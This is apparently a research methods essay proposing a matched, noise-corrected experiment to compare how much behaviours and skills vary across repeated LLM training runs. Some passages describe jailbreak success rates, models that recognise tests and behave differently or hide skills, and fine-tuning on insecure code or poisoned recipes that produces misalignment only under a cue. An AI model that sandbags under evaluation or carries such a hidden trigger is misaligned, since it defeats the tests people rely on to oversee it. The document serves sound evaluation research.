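Nobody seems to have trained a model many times, tested every copy on matched skills and behaviours, and removed the noise before comparing the two. Researchers have done most of these steps in separate studies, so a fair experiment would mainly have to combine them.

### The training run as the unit

Asking one model more questions makes its score more precise but doesn't show how another training run would turn out. To estimate sensitivity, researchers need more runs.

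Training a model again with the same seed does not reproduce it. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more with its original seed, starting weights, code and data, but on their own machines. They compared the models by which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) worked on each. The new copies were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds were. Small irregularities in how the chips do arithmetic apparently changed the outcome. Researchers should therefore save the weights of every run.

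Chance also enters at each stage of a run. Chang and colleagues pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes, post-trained each model with two different seeds, and compared how often jailbreaks worked on the results. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Among models built from the same recipe, the post-training seed explains only about 37% of the variance (19 parts out of 51), though the published intervals are wide. Researchers who repeated only the post-training would probably miss most of the variation in this behaviour.

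The random arm of the experiment would therefore consist of 20 complete runs of one recipe, each with its own pretraining and post-training.

### Directed changes in a separate arm

The second arm changes the recipe on purpose. Unlike the documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, which targeted only dispositions, its changes should target skills and behaviours equally. A balanced set might contain four changes:

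- replacing 1% of the pretraining text with documents about one behaviour
- replacing 1% with documents about one skill
- adding a small reward for a playful style
- altering the learning-rate schedule

Training all 16 combinations of these changes twice takes 32 runs. To measure the effect of each change, we can then compare the 16 runs that had it with the 16 that didn't. If we used the same 32 runs to test the changes one at a time, each comparison would have only about six runs on each side.

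*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a design of this kind to test ingredients of small language models. It trained one of 16 configurations five times and the other 15 twice each, then pooled the repeats to estimate the variance between runs:

σ² = [4s² + ½ Σδ²]/19.

Here s² is the variance among the five runs, and δ is the difference between the two runs of each other configuration. The five runs provide four independent comparisons, and the 15 pairs provide one each. The total of 19 is what 20 runs of a single recipe would provide, so a directed arm can also measure random variation. Pooling assumes that every configuration varies equally between runs, and two seeds per configuration are too few to confirm this.

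Before they had repeated runs, the researchers had to infer the noise from the effects themselves, assuming that most ingredients did nothing. This gave a noise estimate of 0.0102 for each effect on the loss scale. The repeated runs imply about 0.0018 for the same single-seed comparison, less than a fifth as much.

A directed change can raise one behaviour and lower another, so the plain average of the shifts could be zero even if every behaviour moved. If Δ is the shift in one property and e is its standard error, a better summary is

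directed sensitivity = √(average of Δ² − average of e²).

Subtracting e² matters because noise alone makes every Δ² larger than zero.

### Choosing skills and behaviours by one rule

Researchers could get either answer by choosing stable skills and erratic behaviours, or the reverse. To prevent this, they would start with a long list of skills and behaviours. Two people who have seen no results would then mark each one as tested by training or left open, as the coverage view requires. Almost any property affects the loss on some pretraining document, so they would need a cutoff for "tested", such as affecting the loss on at least one training example in 10,000.

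The researchers would then randomly draw four skills and four behaviours that training tests, and four of each that it leaves open. Marking every item on the list as tested or left open would also show what share of the skills, and what share of the behaviours, are tested in training. The best defence of the asymmetry claim depends on those two shares.

Researchers also need to choose their analysis before they see the data. Before collecting any answers, Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, recorded four predictions and the observation that would count against each one. Hung also ran the same analysis on artificial data with no real effect, to see what estimates could arise by chance. The estimates should have been zero, but their 95th percentile was 0.365. To compare skills and behaviours, researchers would simulate runs in which the two vary equally and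 check how often their method still finds a gap.

### Matching the tests

Each of the 16 properties would get 200 prompts, with ten responses to each prompt under the same sampling settings. The prompts for a behaviour should cover about as many topics and situations as the prompts for a skill.

Starting rates should also match. In a trial run excluded from the results, the researchers would adjust the prompts until each property scores between 30% and 70%, for example by making a skill test harder or giving a model more reason to flatter. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), one safety score had a reliability of only 0.60, even though the judges agreed, because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, leaving little difference to detect.

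Matching excludes behaviours that almost never occur even under pressure, and these may be the most dangerous. For those, researchers could use a continuous measure, as Haseeb and Tahir did when they compared the probabilities a model assigns to a misaligned answer and an aligned one. They could measure rare skills the same way, by comparing the probabilities of a correct answer and a wrong one.

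The prompts should also come in several formats. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations, in five question formats, including a forced choice, a request for an exchange rate, and a scale of increasing costs. Of the variance between models' preferences, 87.6% depended on the format and 12.4% would hold across formats. Hung estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. This was a small study from a research sprint, and preferences about a model's own treatment may be unusually sensitive to wording. Still, if a behaviour test used one format and a skill test used ten, the behaviour would look less stable for that reason alone.

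Finally, the researchers would measure every property in two ways. The default score is the average over a fixed set of ordinary wordings. The best-effort score is the highest score from any of, say, six fixed methods, such as giving worked examples of a skill or using a system prompt that encourages the behaviour. They would then compare properties using the same type of score.

Taking the highest of six noisy scores favours scores that are high by luck. To deal with the same problem, Chang and colleagues used half of a model's responses to pick the jailbreaks that worked best on it and the other half to measure their success. Researchers can do the same when choosing the best elicitation method.

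### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Truong and Koyejo use to separate models, items and raters, can also separate runs, prompts and responses. For one property, the score of run j on prompt i in response s is

X = μ + run_j + prompt_i + (run × prompt)_ji + noise_jis,

where μ is the overall average. The prompt term covers prompts that draw the behaviour out of every run. It cancels when all runs face the same prompts. The run × prompt term covers cases where one run finds a particular prompt easier than other runs do. The noise term is the difference between repeated responses by one run to one prompt. Only the run term measures how far the models differ on the property as a whole.

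To estimate the parts, let P be the number of prompts and S the number of responses to each. The researchers calculate three mean squares:

- M_run is PS times the variance of the runs' average scores.
- M_run×prompt is S times the variance left in the averages for each run and prompt, once the overall effects of the run and the prompt are removed.
- M_noise is the average variance among repeated responses to the same prompt.

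Then

variance of run = (M_run − M_run×prompt)/(PS)

variance of run × prompt = (M_run×prompt − M_noise)/S.

Since each response is a yes or a no, researchers would fit the same terms to the log-odds with a logistic model and also report the plain rates. The run term has the same meaning as Jordan's corrected variance. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applied this split to agents trained to navigate maps, with 30 training seeds for each type of agent, though it compared types of memory with each other rather than skills with dispositions.

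Splitting the variance fully requires repeated responses under each combination of conditions. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had only one score per combination, so it could not separate the highest-order interaction from error. It also followed the usual practice of replacing negative variance estimates with zero. Estimates can be negative because the method subtracts one noisy number from another. Replacing each negative estimate with zero would bias an average over eight skills upwards, so researchers should average the raw estimates first and set the result to zero only if it is negative.

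### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers test 20 runs of one recipe on eight skills and eight behaviours, with 200 prompts for each skill or behaviour and ten responses per prompt. That comes to 640,000 responses under default prompting. Starting rates are near 50%. The split gives these averages, in squared log-odds.

| Source of variance in one score | Skill | Behaviour |
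|---|---|---|
| Real differences between runs | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Run × prompt (1.0 per prompt, over 200 prompts) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Sampling noise (2,000 responses) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Total observed | 0.047 | 0.167 |

The real standard deviation is 0.20 for a skill and 0.40 for a behaviour, or about 5 and 10 percentage points at a starting rate of 50%. Suppose also that the average correlation across runs is 0.2, both between two skills and between two behaviours. By the averaging formula, the average of eight skills or eight behaviours has 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 times the variance of a single one.

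Suppose a second team tests the same 20 runs in the usual way. It compares the average of all eight skills with a single behaviour, which it measures with one response to each of 50 prompts. Noise then adds 0.10 to the behaviour's variance.

| Comparison | Spread of skills | Spread of behaviours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight skills averaged, one behaviour, noise left in | 0.11 | 0.51 | 4.5 |
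| Eight skills averaged, one behaviour, noise removed | 0.11 | 0.40 | 3.7 |
| One skill, one behaviour, noise removed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Eight skills averaged, eight behaviours averaged, noise removed | 0.11 | 0.22 | 2.0 |

On equal terms, behaviours are twice as sensitive as skills, but the usual comparison makes them look 4.5 times as sensitive. Comparing averages gives the same ratio here as comparing single properties, because behaviours are as correlated with one another as skills are. If behaviours were more correlated with one another than skills are, the ratio for averages would be larger than the ratio for single properties.

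The researchers would next look at the four groups separately.

| Real spread of one property | Training tests it | Training leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Behaviours | 0.28 | 0.49 |

In this example, behaviours vary twice as much as skills within each column, and properties that training leaves open vary about 1.7 times as much as tested ones within each row. Both the kind of property and its coverage in training affect the amount of variation.

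These groups are equal in size by design, but real skills and behaviours may not divide so evenly. If the marked list showed that training tests 80% of skills and 30% of behaviours, the researchers could weight the variances by those shares. The typical spread would then be 0.17 for skills and 0.44 for behaviours, a ratio of 2.6. That ratio describes the difference a developer would see in practice, while the ratio of 2.0 isolates the effect of being a behaviour rather than a skill.

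The variance split also helps to plan the next test, a step that Truong and Koyejo call a decision study. Collecting ten times as many responses to the same 200 prompts would only reduce the noise variance from 0.007 to 0.0052. Spreading the same total number of responses over ten times as many prompts would reduce it to 0.0007. But neither would improve the estimate much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 runs.

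### How few runs mislead

With J runs, the estimated standard deviation between runs has a relative error of roughly 1/√(2(J − 1)), even if every score is exact. The ratio of the spread in skills to the spread in behaviours is less certain still, because both spreads are estimates. The last column below shows how uncertain an estimated ratio of 2.0 would be when each spread is that of an average of eight. The figures hold if both averages are normally distributed across runs and a run's skill average is unrelated to its behaviour average.

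| Runs | Relative error of the estimated spread | 95% interval around a ratio of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.3 to 12.5 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.6 to 6.2 |
| 10 | 24% | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| 20 | 16% | 1.3 to 3.2 |

With three runs, the result is compatible with anything from skills being three times as sensitive as behaviours to behaviours being twelve times as sensitive as skills. Even with ten runs, the result barely rules out equal sensitivity.

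Comparing individual skills with individual behaviours is more precise, because each of the eight skills and eight behaviours gives its own estimate. In the worked example, the interval with 20 runs would be roughly 1.6 to 2.5. But that interval applies only to the 16 properties the researchers sampled, and eight other skills might vary more or less.

A result based on a few runs can also look more precise than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, trained agents with 20 seeds on each task. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 didn't. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes three seeds as the minimum for dividing variance among its sources, and warns that the individual shares are imprecise. It tested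 34 quality measures for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for interpreting a model's internal activity. Only nine rated the same design best with all three training seeds.

The bell-curve assumption fails when runs split into groups, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT models did on sentence structure. Researchers should therefore plot all 20 scores for every property, because the standard deviation alone would not show that one run had failed completely.

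### What each result would mean

The answer depends on three ratios. The unmatched ratio comes from the usual comparison and was 4.5 in the example. The matched ratio compares behaviours with skills in the same column of the table of four groups, and was 2.0. The weighted ratio accounts for how many skills and behaviours are tested by training, and was 2.6. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as "near 1", for example an interval that lies entirely between 0.67 and 1.5.

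| Matched ratio | Weighted ratio | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| About as large as the unmatched ratio | Also large | The asymmetry claim as its supporters state it |
| Clearly above 1 but well below the unmatched ratio | Above 1 | The weak form of the artifact hypothesis: the gap is real but exaggerated |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The strong form of the artifact hypothesis |
| Near 1, with left-open properties varying more than tested ones | Clearly above 1 | The coverage view |
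| Near 1 for single properties, above 1 for averages of eight | Either | A narrower asymmetry claim: behaviours shift together more than skills do |
| Interval includes both 1 and the unmatched ratio | Either | None, until there are more runs |

The invented result falls in the second row. It also partly supports the coverage view, because properties that were left open varied more, but coverage can't explain why tested behaviours varied twice as much as tested skills.

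The researchers would fill in the table separately for the random and directed arms, and for default and best-effort scores, because the answers could differ. For example, behaviours might vary more than skills by default but not at best effort, which would mean that training details affect what models usually do more than what they can do. Advocates of the asymmetry claim might say this is what they meant. But if default skills varied as much as default behaviours, the contrast would be between typical and maximum performance, not between dispositions and capabilities.

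### Threats to the comparison

Forgetting facts can raise a model's sycophancy rate, so lost skill can look like bad behaviour. To catch this, Domingues and colleagues flag any model whose average capability falls by more than five points while its misalignment rises. That rule would miss the loss of one narrow skill. Easy questions, like those of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, give more protection. Researchers could go further by also asking each sycophancy question in a neutral form, without the user's mistaken opinion, and keeping only the questions that nearly every run answers correctly in that form. They would use the same set of questions for all runs.

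Discarding incoherent answers can raise a model's measured misalignment rate even when the number of misaligned answers stays the same. Suppose a model gives 10 misaligned answers out of 100, and a second run differs only in that 30 of the harmless answers have become gibberish. If the researchers discard the gibberish, the rate rises from 10% to 14%. Hung found that missing answers were far from random. Three of the eight models gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis, and one format produced usable answers 72% of the time and another 92%. It is safest to report the rate twice, counting every incoherent answer first as harmless and then as harmful, which gives bounds of 10% and 40% for the second run.

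Random mistakes by a judge add noise, which the variance split removes, but consistent mistakes are harder to deal with. If a judge gives blunt answers lower scores, and some runs are blunter than others, this bias will look like a real difference in behaviour. Truong and Koyejo point out that two judges can agree with each other and share the same bias, so adding judges doesn't solve this. To check for it, researchers can have the judge also score answers to skill tests that have an answer key, then see how much more the runs appear to differ under the judge than under the key.

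People should also label a sample of the responses. In Chang and colleagues' study, two authors labelled 1,200 responses without knowing which model had written them. The correlation between two models' weaknesses was higher if the models shared a pretraining run, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's. The judge's labels may therefore exaggerate the difference.

**Models that recognise tests.** A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use, or hide a skill. If some runs recognise tests more often than others, their scores may differ even if their everyday behaviour is the same. Researchers could write half the prompts to resemble real users' requests and half to resemble standard tests, then check whether the runs rank in the same order on both. They could also count how often each run mentions a test in its written reasoning,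 though this would miss a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

A directed change can alter a disposition in a way that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They then asked the models the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, both alone and with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as text inside Python code, a format that resembled the training examples.

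| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o trained on data with 20% insecure code, the coding prompt raised the log-odds of a misaligned answer by more than 4. A test without that prompt would have shown almost no effect of the training data.

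The cue can be ordinary. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a question about making a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Its accuracy on a test of truthfulness didn't fall, so a capability benchmark would not have revealed the change either. Models trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues after further training on as many as 10,000 harmless examples.

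Under the coding prompt, the average rate across questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at three of the shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap.

In the directed arm, researchers know what they added to the training data, so they can include prompts that share its format or subject. They should do this for skills as well, since a model may also show a skill only in the format in which it learned it. In the random arm nobody has planted a cue, so researchers can only vary the format widely, and no finite set of prompts can show that a disposition is unchanged under every cue.

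### A cheaper version

The full design needs about 50 complete training runs, which is affordable for small models but not for the largest. Researchers could start with already released models, and the best set for this purpose is Chang and colleagues' 150 models of about one billion weights, which come with a judge's label for each prompt. Three pretraining runs for each of 25 recipes give 50 independent comparisons between runs. If the spread between runs is the same for every recipe, that is enough to estimate it to within about 10%.

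These models already supply the random arm for one behaviour, refusal of disguised harmful requests. The prompts also include 1,774 harmless requests, so researchers could measure a second behaviour, refusal of requests a model should answer. The comparison still needs a matched set of narrow skills, but testing those requires no new training. The 25 recipes could serve as a directed arm, although they differ by much more than a small change.

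Fine-tuning one public model 20 times with different seeds would also take little compute, but it would measure only the variation that arises after pretraining, which was the smaller part of the variation in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results.

Some of the necessary data may already exist unpublished. Bakman and colleagues ran most of their experiments with three seeds but reported the average. If researchers published every run's answers to every prompt, others could pool the differences within each group of three, as *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* pooled its pairs. Thirty groups of three would provide 60 independent comparisons, more than any single recipe is likely to get.

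| Part of the design | Who has supplied it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Many complete runs, tested for a behaviour | Chang and colleagues | Matched narrow skills |
| Many pretraining runs, tested for skills and gender bias | van der Wal and colleagues | Noise correction and post-training |
| Skills and dispositions in the same runs | Itzhak and colleagues | More than three seeds, log-odds and noise correction |
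| Directed changes with harmless controls | Domingues and colleagues | Repeated runs |
| Prompts that contain cues from training | Dubiński and colleagues | The same test for skills |
| A common formula for skills and dispositions | Romero-Alvarado and colleagues | Retrained models |
| The variance split, with rules fixed in advance | *Memory or a Clock?* and Hung | Skills and behaviours in retrained language models |

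Reanalysing Itzhak and colleagues' experiment may be the quickest way to start. The code and the 12 models from their main experiment are public, with three seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. For 30 of the biases, there are 200 scenarios with five variations each, so researchers could separate differences between runs from differences between prompts. Three seeds per pairing leave only eight independent comparisons, so the estimated spread between seeds would still be uncertain by about a quarter. But the reanalysis would show whether the small gap between biases and knowledge remains once both are on the same scale and the noise is removed.
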